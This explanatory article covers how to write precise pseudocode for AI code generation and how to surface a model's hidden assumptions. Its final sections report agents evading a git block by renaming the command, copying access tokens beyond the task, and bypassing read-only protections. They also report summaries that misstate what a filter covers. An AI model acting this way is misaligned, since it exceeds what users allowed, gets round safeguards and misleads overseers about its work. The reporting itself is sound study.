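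Even with a clear rounding rule, the choice of number type can change the result. The commission function's author wants half a cent to round up, so the 0.035 commission on an order of 0.70 at 5% should become 0.04. Most languages store 0.70 and 0.05 as binary approximations by default. The product of these approximations is slightly below 0.035, so a program that correctly rounds halves up returns 0.03. A program that uses decimal arithmetic returns 0.04. The repaired line is "fee = amount × rate, calculated exactly in decimal, then rounded to cents, with half a cent rounded up".

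### Copies and updates

The line "replace each number with the smaller of itself and the number before it" leaves open when the list changes. A program can calculate all the new values from the old list, or it can change the list as it goes, so that each step uses the results of earlier steps. If the last number counts as the one before the first, the first program turns 1, 3, 3 into 1, 1, 3, and the second turns it into 1, 1, 1.

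Chen and colleagues found this difference in a translation from Python to Java. The Python program built a new list, but DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's direct translation changed the existing one in place. When the same model first wrote pseudocode, it described the result as "a new array where each element is" the smaller of the two values, and specifying "a new array" was enough for it to then write a correct Java program.

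A function can also change data that its caller still needs. "Sort the orders by date" could mean sorting the caller's list or sorting a copy. Both versions may return the same commission, so the author has to check the list after the call to tell them apart. If the list was sorted by customer name before the call, only the version that sorts a copy keeps that order. The author can rule out changing the caller's list by writing "Use a copy of orders, sorted by date, and leave orders unchanged."

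Updating variables that depend on each other raises the same question. In an example from Saha and colleagues, a Python program replaces a, b and c with b, c and a + b + c, all at once. The model's pseudocode did this in separate steps. It saved the old value of a but overwrote b before calculating the new c. Starting from 0, 0, 1, the Python program makes c equal to 1, while the pseudocode makes it 2. The translated program followed the pseudocode exactly. An author who writes "a becomes b, b becomes c, and c becomes the sum of the three" doesn't specify whether to add the old or updated values. The author can remove this ambiguity by writing "First calculate next = a + b + c from the old values, then set a = b, b = c and c = next".

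### Wording, missing values and order

Technical terms shorten pseudocode, but the model may misread them. On 16 Python problems, GPT-4o-mini did worse with PseudoEval's pseudocode than with the original problem description, and Wu and colleagues attribute some of these failures to phrases like "cumulative sums". In their example, a game removes players from a circle. The pseudocode calculates each player's position from the cumulative sums of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on (0, 1, 3, 6 and so on), but the generated program used the original numbers instead of their sums. For five players and a step of 2, the correct program leaves players 4 and 5, while the generated one leaves nobody.

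The phrase has a settled meaning, so code that does something else departs from the pseudocode rather than filling a gap in it. The author can still make such a departure less likely by adding the first few values, such as "mul takes the values 0, 1, 3, 6, ...".

One task in Yang and colleagues' benchmark is to return the strings in a list that "contain given pattern", wording that allows at least three programs. The pattern may be literal text or a regular expression, a notation in which a* stands for any number of a's, including none. Given the strings aaa, aa, a and b and the pattern a*, a program that looks for the literal text returns nothing. A program that compares the regular expression with each whole string returns aaa, aa and a, which is the result Yang and colleagues list. But their own program accepts a string if any part of it matches, so it also returns b, where a* matches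 zero a's.

The difference between matching a whole string and matching only part of it also matters in ordinary software. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to translate a C++ function that checks whether an identifier consists of two capital letters and four digits. The Java version looked for this sequence anywhere in the text, so it would accept AB12345, which has one digit too many. The model got it right after the researchers told it that the C++ function requires a full match and gave it a summary and some test cases, though the example doesn't show which of these helped. An author can state this requirement in pseudocode by writing "the whole text must be two capital letters followed by four digits".

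A few more words are often enough to specify how the code should handle missing values, special cases and ties. The third line in the table comes from Yang and colleagues. The fourth is adapted from *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Midolo, Tufano and colleagues, 2026).

| Ambiguous line | Two programs that fit it | Distinguishing input | Rewritten line |
|---|---|---|---|
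| Average the ratings | Ignore missing ratings, or count them as 0 | 4, missing, 2 gives 3 or 2 | Average the ratings that exist; if there are none, return "no rating" |
| Give the agent with the largest order a bonus | Choose the first of several equal orders, or the last | Two agents with orders of 50.00 each | If several orders are equally large, choose the earliest; if they have the same time, the lowest order number |
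| Sort the list and return the unique elements in it | Return them in ascending order, or in any order | 8, 1 gives 1, 8 or 8, 1 | Return each different element once, in ascending order |
| Convert the number to binary with no leading zeros | Keep a single zero, or remove every leading zero | 0 gives "0" or an empty text | Add: zero gives "0", and negative numbers start with a minus sign |

The third line shows why it is worth running an input that is supposed to distinguish two programs. Yang and colleagues use the list 4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1 and give 4, 3, 1, 2, 5 as the output of the program that doesn't sort its result. In the standard Python interpreter, that program happens to return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the same as the program that sorts. An author who tried only this list would conclude that the wording made no difference, but the two programs give different outputs for the list 8, 1.

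A value that stands for "nothing found" can also replace a real result. One Python program in PseudoEval returns the largest sum among certain stretches of a list, or 0 if no stretch qualifies. DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode for it returns the larger of the best sum and 0, so if the only qualifying stretch is -1, -2, it gives 0 instead of -3. A person could easily make the same misstatement by writing "return 0 if there is no positive result". The author can avoid this by giving both cases: "if at least one stretch qualifies, return the best sum, even if it is negative; if none does, return 0".

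### Errors and simultaneous access

"Read the orders from the file and save them" describes only what happens when every line is valid. Suppose the third of five lines is damaged. A program that stops at the first error saves two orders, and one that skips bad lines saves four. A third program might check the whole file first and save none. All three fit the pseudocode, and all three pass a test that uses a valid file. One possible fix is to write "check all lines first; if any is damaged, save nothing and report the line numbers".

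The most difficult gap concerns programs that run at the same time. An author might describe the payment of a commission like this:

```
if the commission for March is unpaid:
    pay it
    mark it as paid
```

A program can perform these as three separate steps, or it can prevent other runs from interfering. If the steps are separate and two runs start together, both may find the commission unpaid before either marks it as paid, and the agent receives the money twice. The distinguishing input therefore includes the timing of the runs, and no single run reveals the difference. The researchers tested the LeetCode programs in Chen and colleagues' study and the programs in PseudoEval one run at a time, so those tests don't reveal it either.

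Asking for a lock is not a full repair, because the program may crash between two steps. If it pays first and crashes, the next run pays again. If it marks the commission as paid first and then crashes, the agent gets nothing. The author has to decide how the program should recover:

```
change the status from "unpaid" to "in progress",
    in one database operation that only one run can complete
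only the run that made this change pays, then sets the status to "paid"
after a crash, if the status is still "in progress",
    ask the bank whether it made the payment before trying again
```

### How much to settle

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people with training in software requirements each write a Python function with ChatGPT-4o. The function either suggested times for a meeting or checked whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. A third of the participants wrote no specification. Another third filled in a template with headings such as goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest also had to state forbidden behaviour, edge cases, rules for ties and properties that hold in every valid run. Compared with no specification, the simple template reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7%, and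 the detailed one by 47.2%.

The participants wrote prose, and some of the tests relied on rules that the researchers considered plausible but had left out of the task. Part of the gain may therefore come from participants guessing those rules. An author who knows the rules doesn't have to guess, so 47.2% is only a rough guide. The contrast between the two templates is more informative. Headings alone did little, and indentation and the words "if" and "for" probably do little too when the sentences between them stay vague.

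Saha and colleagues had GPT-4 translate 164 Python functions into Java through three kinds of description. With pseudocode, 77.4% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 67.7% for structured prose and 73.2% for a description of the control flow. But programs written from pseudocode failed to compile less often. Among the programs that compiled, the pass rates were about 80% for pseudocode, 78% for structured prose and 82% for control flow. Pseudocode evidently helped the model write valid Java, but there is little sign that it helped with the logic.

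Extra detail can also cause problems. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 47 programming problems on which models consistently did better after the researchers made the description less precise. Because the problems were chosen for that improvement, they can't show that vagueness helps in general, but they do show that extra detail sometimes hurts. More text also means more to maintain. When Onagh and Nayebi added a requirement, more submissions with detailed specifications than with less detailed ones lost some behaviour that had worked before, although each lost less of it.

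The commission function shows how quickly the text grows. This version settles the gaps in the original seven lines and corrects the misstatement about partial refunds:

```
commission(orders, start, end, rate):
    # amounts are whole cents; rate is an exact decimal such as 0.05
    # start and end are days in the shop's time zone
    total = 0
    for each order placed on or after start and before the day after end:
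        if the order has no amount, stop and report its number
        kept = amount - refund (an empty refund field means 0)
        fee = kept × rate, rounded to a whole cent, half a cent up
        total = total + fee
    return total, leaving orders unchanged
    # examples at rate 0.05: 250 earns 13; 244 earns 12;
    # 1000 with 400 refunded earns 30
```

The pseudocode is at least as long as a Python version would be, so the author has avoided some syntax and little else, which is close to what Dijkstra predicted about programming in ordinary language. Someone who knows the shop's rules but not Python will still find it easier to check. No author could settle every question, and this pseudocode leaves open whether a refund in April reduces the commission for March, so the result depends on the day the function runs.

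The examples at the end are the easiest part to write. The 50 practitioners whom Midolo and colleagues surveyed said they used examples less often than other kinds of detail, but considered them useful. An example specifies the program's behavior only for the cases it covers. The first example alone would also fit a program that always rounds up, so the second is there to rule that out.

*AssumptionMiner* (2026) defines an implicit assumption as one that doesn't appear in the request but that the code treats as true, where an alternative would also satisfy the request but change the observable behaviour on at least one input. An author can start from this definition when deciding which choices to specify in pseudocode. It excludes variable names and most choices of method, but still includes choices that nobody cares about, such as the exact wording of a log message. The author should therefore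 specify a choice if it changes the results and one of those results would be unacceptable.

"Results" has to include more than returned values. In one of *AssumptionMiner*'s examples, a program scrambles passwords with either MD5 or bcrypt before storing them. The two methods produce different text for every password, but the difference that matters to the author is that bcrypt is deliberately slow, so a thief who steals the stored text needs much longer to guess the passwords. Requirements for speed, cost and security belong in the pseudocode when they matter.

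Pseudocode can usually leave the method open if it describes the result. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a C++ program used a logarithm to count the binary digits of a number. All five models made mistakes when they translated it directly into Rust. The published example rounds the logarithm up, which gives two digits for the number 4 instead of three. When the models worked from pseudocode that specified only the "number of bits required" to represent the number, four of the five wrote a correct program.

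Models differ in how much they can fill in. In an example from Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reduced a C++ solution of 37 lines, including comments, to five lines of pseudocode by naming the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a classic method for finding prime numbers. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model implemented it in all three languages, while the small Phi-3.5 did worse and never succeeded in Rust. An author who changes a well-known method should write out the change, because Chen and colleagues found that models tend to produce the standard version when the pseudocode doesn't mention the change.

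Where several results are equally good, the author can write that too. For example, the author can add the three words "in any order" to "Return the customers" so that whoever writes the tests knows not to require a particular order.

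## Finding the model's assumptions before accepting its code

Even careful pseudocode leaves some choices to the model. Before accepting the code, an author can look for these choices by asking the model for questions or a list of its assumptions, comparing several programs written from the same pseudocode, approving or rejecting proposed test cases, or having a model translate the code back into pseudocode.

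### Questions and lists of assumptions

The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt, such as "Before you write any code, ask about everything the text leaves open". Useful questions about the original commission function would be whether orders from the last day of the period count and how to round half a cent.

Answers to clarifying questions can make a large difference. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 100 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork into programming tasks whose opening request omits important requirements. A coding agent first questions a second model, which plays the client and knows all the requirements, and then writes the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% after asking, the highest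 of the nine models. The conditions were favourable because the agents were told to ask questions and the simulated client always replied, with a third model checking each reply.

Agents asked for information much less often in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *AM-Bench* took 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions of a shared directory, and removed or blurred the goal, the context or the restrictions. Five models worked on the tasks in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. The agents asked for information in 32% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 5% when the restrictions were missing. They finished the task in 78% of the runs with missing restrictions, and every finished run broke a restriction that the request no longer mentioned.

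An agent can finish a task without knowing what it must not do, whereas it soon gets stuck if it doesn't know the goal. Most gaps in pseudocode also let the agent finish, because a commission function, for example, runs whichever way it rounds half a cent. The harness affected how often agents asked questions, even with the same models. In one of the four harnesses, agents asked in 27% of the runs with incomplete information, compared with 9 to 11% in the others.

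*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) contains underspecified programming problems, each with a list of questions a model should ask, so needless questions can be counted as well as missed ones. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 419 of these problems and 80 fully specified ones to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing at most five questions per problem. They compared four ways of choosing the questions. In the first three, the model decides whether to ask, a second agent reviews that decision, or a tool derives questions from disagreements between generated programs. The fourth, their own CONTRA method, proposes many questions and keeps those whose answers change a program's results. The table gives averages over the four models.

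| How the questions arise | Share of the asked questions that were needed | Share of the needed questions that the model asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | 42% | 19% |
| A second agent reviews the decision | 33% | 24% |
| Disagreements between programs | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

When GPT-5.5 decided for itself, 59% of its questions were needed, but it asked only 15% of the questions on the list. An author who gets no questions from a model therefore has little reason to think the text is complete. The figures for needless questions are probably somewhat too high, because any question that doesn't match the list counts as needless, even if a real author would have welcomed it. Fang and colleagues also ran the models at a low reasoning setting.

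Many needless questions are about things the user has already settled. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, 23% had nothing to do with any requirement, and 24% were about something the user had left out. Needless questions about style are also common. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, style questions made up 88% of the questions Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on one group of fully specified tasks.

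Changing the instructions helps only partly. When *Ambig-DS* encouraged agents to ask questions, they asked more of both the needed and the needless ones. When it discouraged them, they asked fewer of both, and often chose a default without mentioning that the text was ambiguous. Asking more questions isn't necessarily more useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask relevant questions that the user could answer. Coding agents did as well with its questions as with GPT-5's, although it asked an average of 3.0 per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

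An author can discourage needless questions by requiring each one to state the choice, two possible answers, and an input for which those answers give different results. For example, a model could write, "Does an order from the end day count? An order of 10.00 on that day earns 0.50 if it does and nothing if it doesn't." A question about variable names can't take this form. Asking more than once can also help. Fang and colleagues had the models look for further questions in several rounds, and after about four rounds the models had produced most of the questions on the benchmark's list, along with many needless ones.

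Instead of questions, the author can ask the model for a list of its assumptions along with the code. This doesn't delay the work, but the author then has to check that the code matches the list. Li and colleagues had each agent explain the requirements in one run and write the software in another. For 6 to 8% of the requirements, depending on the model, the explanation was right but the software failed the corresponding tests. Because the two runs were separate, this only roughly indicates how often a list would misdescribe its own program. The author can check a listed assumption such as "half a cent rounds up" by running the function on a single order of 2.50.

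### Comparing several programs

A model that doesn't ask about a choice may still make it differently each time it writes the program. The author can have it write several programs from the same pseudocode, then run them on the same inputs and look for inputs that give different results.

Suppose a model does this for the original commission function, and its programs differ in three ways: whether they count the end day, whether they round half a cent up or to the nearest even cent, and whether they round each fee or only the total. These choices combine into eight programs. The table shows what each returns for three orders of 2.50 at a rate of 5%, the last placed on the end day.

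| What the program rounds | Half a cent goes | Result if the end day counts | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fee | up | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Each fee | to the even digit | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Only the total | up | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Only the total | to the even digit | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The author only needs to work out the right result for this one input, without knowing that these three choices exist. The author wants 0.39, and only one of the eight programs returns that. If the answer were 0.38, two programs would remain, because 0.375 rounds to 0.38 under either rounding rule. Running both on a single order of 2.50 would then distinguish them.

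Four of the eight programs depart from the pseudocode by rounding only the total. Comparing outputs therefore reveals both departures from the pseudocode and gaps in it, and the author has to check the text to tell them apart. If a tool turned the difference between 0.39 and 0.38 into the question "Should the function round each fee or only the total?", the pseudocode would already contain the answer. This probably explains why so few of the questions generated from disagreements between programs were needed. Fang and colleagues point out that programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug.

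The comparison also depends on the inputs. All eight programs agree on the developer's original test, which uses two ordinary orders. The test inputs should therefore include the first and last permitted values, ties, empty lists and several small amounts whose rounding errors can add up.

### Approving or rejecting test cases

With eight programs, an author can read all the results. With a hundred, a tool has to decide which differences are worth showing. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, developed a method for this called TiCoder, which works as follows:

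1. The author describes a function in words and gives its name and inputs.
2. A model writes a set of programs and a set of tests, each with an input and an expected result.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the author the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The author marks the test as right, wrong or undefined. "Undefined" is for inputs that the function should never receive.
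5. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and returns to step 3, until it has no tests left or has asked a set number of questions.
6. The author receives the approved tests and the remaining programs. Those that pass the most generated tests come first.

To rank a test t, TiCoder counts the programs that pass it, G⁺, and the programs that fail it, G⁻, and calculates

score(t) = min(G⁺, G⁻) / max(G⁺, G⁻).

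The score is 1 if half the programs pass and 0 if all of them agree. Programs that crash on the test don't count.

For the commission function, three tests score 1 because each divides the eight programs into two groups of four. One expects 0.50 for a single order of 10.00 on the end day. Another expects 0.13 for a single order of 2.50 in the middle of the period. The third expects 0.33 for three orders of 2.28, also in the middle of the period. Each of these three orders has a fee of 0.114 before rounding, so a program that rounds only the total returns 0.34. The three answers reduce the eight programs to four, then two, then one. Two yes-or-no questions would not always be enough, because their answers have only four possible combinations and there are eight programs.

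The input from the table makes a poor yes-or-no question. A test that expects 0.39 scores only 1/7, and if the author wanted a different program, answering "wrong" would still leave seven programs. Lahiri gives another example in which answering "wrong" provides less information than giving the correct result. Some programs return [2, 2] when asked for the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. Rejecting this result rules out those programs but doesn't specify that the right result is a single 2.

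Fakhoury and colleagues therefore also tested a variant in which the author supplies the correct output. The input from the table is then the most useful, since a single answer leaves one or two programs. But TiCoder scores tests the same way in both variants, so it would still show one of the evenly divided tests first. An author who compares programs by hand and is willing to work out the correct output should choose the input that produces the largest number of different outputs.

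Working out results also gives the author more chances to make a mistake. In the user study, 15 programmers judged programs for three small Python functions. The study lists six of them as working in industry and nine in academia, though Lahiri, one of the paper's authors, later called them professional developers. For each function, GPT-3.5 had generated four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to find the correct program or decide that there wasn't one. Each participant did this once by looking through all five programs, once after marking two tests as right or wrong, and once after supplying the results of two tests.

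| Condition | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Marking tests as right or wrong | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplying results | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the improvement from 40% to 64% and the differences in time are not. One function had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Every participant accepted a test that correctly expected 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, but when participants had to supply the result themselves, half answered 3. That answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so a single mistake can be worse than no answer. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting authors skip a test they aren't sure about. For the commission function, an author who calculates 0.375 and writes down 0.38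 would lose the intended program in the same way.

The study shows that a few well-chosen tests can help people recognise the right program, but it is weaker evidence that tests uncover the assumptions in an author's own pseudocode. The participants worked from written descriptions and could ask the interviewer to clarify them, so they didn't have to discover what they had left out themselves. The researchers had also selected tests that each showed one or two of the programs to be wrong, so a participant who answered correctly had only three or four left to examine. Having fewer programs to choose from would by itself have improved the odds of guessing, though by far less than the measured difference. The functions were short, and nobody had to judge a result that depended on a database or the time of day.

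To test TiCoder on more functions, Fakhoury and colleagues had the reference program answer its yes-or-no questions in the author's place. On MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, GPT-4-turbo's first program was right 70% of the time. TiCoder's top-ranked program was right 81% of the time after one answer and 83% after five, so most of the benefit came from the first question. Real authors would do worse because, unlike the reference program, they make mistakes.

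The proposed tests are often wrong. In the first version of TiCoder, described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test the author saw matched their intent on 61% of the MBPP tasks. On the rest, the author had to answer "wrong" or "undefined". An author who approves tests out of habit would soon discard the right program.

No larger replication of the user study seems to have appeared. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, mentions TiCoder and suggests comparing two approaches, asking developers a few targeted questions and having them approve every test. Targeted questions interrupt developers less but may leave more tests with wrong expected results. CONTRA uses natural-language questions instead of tests, and Fang and colleagues evaluated it against lists of questions, without human authors.

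### When every program makes the same mistake

Comparing programs has a more basic weakness, which TiCoder shares. If every program contains the same misreading, they all return the same wrong result and nothing alerts the author. Suppose all eight programs for the commission function skip any order with a refund, even a partial one. A test that expects 0.30 for an order of 10.00 with 4.00 refunded would reveal the mistake, but all eight programs fail it. Its score is 0 divided by 8, so TiCoder ranks it last, together with the tests that every program passes.

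Generating more programs doesn't necessarily help, as Richter and Papadakis's experiment with ten programs per task showed. In Fakhoury and colleagues' figures for GPT-4-turbo on MBPP, the top program was correct for 86% of the tasks after five answers that included the right results. At least one of the model's hundred programs was correct for 87%. Five answers were therefore enough to find a correct program for nearly every task that had one, but more answers couldn't help with the remaining 13%. Some of those tasks may have been too difficult, or their tests may have been faulty.

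An author can catch some of the mistakes that the programs share by also reading results on which they agree. Checking one example for each rule in the pseudocode is manageable. For the commission function, the examples would include an order with a partial refund. If the shop kept 6.00 from that order, a fee of 0 ought to look wrong. The author has to choose such inputs from knowledge of the business, since comparing the programs won't identify them.

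CONTRA instead has the model write programs that differ on purpose. The model first proposes a question, such as "How does the function round half a cent?", and two possible answers. It then writes three programs that round up and three that round to the even digit, and CONTRA runs all six on at least seven inputs. A result counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group produce it, so a bug in one program can't create a difference by itself. If the two groups give different results for some input, the question goes to the next stage. The question reveals the choice even if ordinary runs would all have rounded to the even digit.

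Running the programs removes some good questions as well as bad ones. When Fang and colleagues left this step out with GPT-5-mini, only 28% of the questions it asked were needed, down from 36%, but it asked 39% of the needed questions, up from 35%. One reason may be that the inputs sometimes don't reveal the difference. At a rate of 5%, only one amount in twenty produces exactly half a cent, so seven randomly chosen single orders have about a 70% chance of never testing the rounding rule. The model can choose better inputs, but agreement between the two groups still doesn't prove that the answers are equivalent.

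CONTRA also needs a question to start from, and it deliberately drops questions that the text already answers. This spares the author needless interruptions when the pseudocode is right, but it can also keep the author from noticing a misstatement. For example, "If refunded, skip it" appears to settle whether a partly refunded order earns commission, so CONTRA may drop that question before the author can see it and correct the line.

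### Translating the code back into pseudocode

Back-translation needs only one program. A model describes the finished code in pseudocode, and the author compares this description with the original pseudocode. Ba and colleagues built CodeZoom for this, an extension to the code editor VS Code that displays the pseudocode next to the code. The author can expand a line into more detailed steps or collapse several lines into one. The author can then edit the pseudocode, and a model makes the corresponding changes to the code once the author confirms them.

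Ba and colleagues tried CodeZoom on two programs of about 500 lines each. The first sends a user's messages to OpenAI's models, and they wanted to add a filter for malicious content. They asked GPT-5-mini for the filter in ordinary prose five times. Once, it added an unrelated feature. The other four times, it filtered new messages but not older ones that the program loads from a file. Its summaries gave the impression that the filter covered everything. The pseudocode from CodeZoom showed three places where messages enter the program. Ba and colleagues expanded one of them to see how the program loads the old messages, then added the filter to all three.

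The second program runs database queries on spreadsheet-like text files. GPT-5-mini wrote it from a one-line request and summarised the result. The pseudocode showed a login step that nobody had requested and the summary didn't mention. It also lacked a step for HAVING, the part of a query that filters grouped results, and the summary had been unclear on this point. Deleting one line of pseudocode and adding three fixed both problems.

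These examples suggest that back-translation is good at exposing extra steps, missing steps and steps in the wrong place. If the commission code rounded only the total, the translation would probably place the rounding after the loop, and the author could see the difference at once. Back-translation could also help with a mistake that every candidate program shares. A translation that says "Skip any order that has a refund, even a partial one" would alert an author who overlooked the same rule in the shorter original.

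Rules about ties are easier to miss. A model could describe either tie rule as "round the fee to cents", the same words that left the choice open. The author can expand that line, but must first suspect a problem. An expanded line such as "use Python's built-in rounding" helps only someone who knows how that function handles ties. Running the code on one order of 2.50 is a quicker and more reliable way to find a gap like this.

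The translation can also be wrong. About one in eight of Saha and colleagues' descriptions contained errors. In later rounds, CodeZoom gives the model the previous pseudocode and the new code so that the wording stays consistent. This makes the two versions of the pseudocode easier to compare, but the model may also repeat an old line that no longer matches the code. Ba and colleagues don't report how often this happens. An author who only wants to check the code can reduce this risk by giving the code to a model in a new session, without the original pseudocode.

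There is little evidence yet on how well this works for other people. Ba and colleagues chose both programs and didn't run a user study. CodeZoom handles one file at a time. It also doesn't link each line of pseudocode to the code behind it, because Ba and colleagues found that models weren't accurate enough at matching the two. A missing step is also easy to overlook unless the reader expects it. Someone who had never heard of HAVING could read the query program's pseudocode and find nothing wrong.

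## When the model departs from clear pseudocode

Checking the finished code sometimes reveals something that the pseudocode clearly rules out. A clarifying question would not have prevented this, because the author had already settled the point.

Researchers who classify errors in generated code have long tried to separate departures from what the author asked for from other bugs. An early scheme, summarised in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), distinguished conflicts with the user's intent from conflicts with the context or with established knowledge. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, separates "requirement deviation", where code diverges from explicit requirements, from faulty logic such as a missing corner case. A newer scheme in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) classes a fault as an error if a perfect debugger could repair the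 code, and as a hallucination if the code relies on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented module. Most departures from pseudocode would count as errors under this test, but the debugger would also need the pseudocode, because the code may be correct for a different task.

### What departures look like in code

Each pseudocode line in the table is clear, and each piece of code could pass for a sensible implementation.

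| Departure | Pseudocode | Finished code | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version of a customised method | Return the median; with an even number of values, take the lower of the middle two | `statistics.median(values)` | 1, 2, 3, 10 gives 2.5 instead of 2 |
| Merged steps | Subtract the discount and round to cents; add tax and round again | One formula with one rounding | 1.14 with 10% off and 20% tax gives 1.23 instead of 1.24 |
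| "Corrected" rule | Treat 1900 as a leap year | `calendar.isleap(year)` | 1900 gives false |
| Hidden failure | If an order has no amount, stop and report its number | `order.get("amount", 0)` | An order without an amount produces a total instead of an error |
| Change elsewhere | Add tax to the invoice total | The patch also edits a rounding function that other pages use | Totals change on a page nobody mentioned |

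Microsoft Excel follows the rule about 1900 for compatibility with an older spreadsheet program, so an author who wants dates that match Excel's needs the rule, even though it looks like a mistake.

*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fall back on a familiar solution when a task changes slightly. GPT-5 altered one element of the logic in each reference solution and adapted the task description to match, keeping the wording and difficulty close to the original. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 fairly difficult Python tasks, Llama 4 Maverick solved 48.6% of the originals but only about 29% of the altered versions. Across the models, altering the logic reduced accuracy by a relative average of 46%, compared with 5% for rewording alone. On the simpler tasks of MBPP+, Maverick's accuracy fell by only about two percentage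 points.

Not all of these failures are reversions to the old solution. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Maverick's programs for the altered BigCodeBench tasks averaged only 0.24 against the original solutions, so many may have been wrong in new ways. Human reviewers also judged about a tenth of the altered tasks harder than the originals, and another tenth easier. The experiment still shows that a model's success on a familiar task is weak evidence that it will succeed on a customised version.

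Merged and missing steps are harder to find by reading, since the shorter code often looks cleaner. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 runs in which agents tried to repair security flaws and confirms 170 silent failures, which it divides into omission, inadequacy and introduction. Tests and reviews by language models were not enough to detect them. The agents worked from security tasks rather than pseudocode, so the count doesn't measure how often models skip a written step.

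The clearest examples of models "correcting" a rule come from puzzles. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Jang, Kim and colleagues altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number stays at two. A reasoning model changed "permanently" to "temporarily" and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. Another model dismissed the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo. No study seems to have measured how often current models do the same to a rule in pseudocode.

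Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 successful patches by 18 models for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests. On average, the tests still passed without 11% of a patch's code blocks. Further checks showed that 89% of these blocks affected the program's behaviour, for example by raising an exception, or catching and ignoring one, on inputs the tests didn't cover.

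Some of that code may be useful, and developers' patches contained slightly more code that the tests don't require than the agents' patches did. But when Goel and colleagues counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, the agents did worse by 4.5 percentage points. Models can also write too few checks. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that 43.1% of the code that earlier models generated was less robust than human code, partly because it lacked error handling. An author therefore needs to check for error handling that the code adds to the pseudocode and for error handling that it leaves out.

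### Changes nobody requested

One case in *Adversarial Review* (2026) shows how an unrequested change can enter a patch. The task was to add a `header_rows` argument to a function that writes tables in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A model working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. In a second setup, a reviewing model generated a question about what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The agent then added a `read()` method, which nobody had requested, and removed an existing class variable. The resulting 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

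In the patches that Goel and colleagues analysed, 18% of the code blocks were outside the functions that the developers had changed. Some of these blocks are acceptable, since a problem can have several good solutions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

Coding agents can also overstep without changing the program's logic. System cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, describe several cases. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) quotes some of them. Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on the git command by giving the command another name. GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a job that the user had only asked it to keep running. Moonshot reports that its model Kimi K3 sometimes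 makes unexpected decisions when it meets minor problems or unclear intentions. These examples don't show how often agents overstep.

Lim and Neo tested three models by having them continue 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user. In one scenario, the user asked only questions such as "why is this slow?" Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest model. In another scenario, the file the agent needed to edit was read-only. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing this protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did. Most sessions contained no overreach, and the models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a severity scale from 1 to 10.

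Stating the limits of a task usually helps. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. Claude Code took unauthorised actions in 17.1% of the scenarios without the statement and in none with it. For the commission function, one line above the pseudocode would be enough: "Change only `commission` and its tests; list anything else that seems wrong." The author can then check the list of changed files in seconds.

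### How reliably agents follow explicit rules

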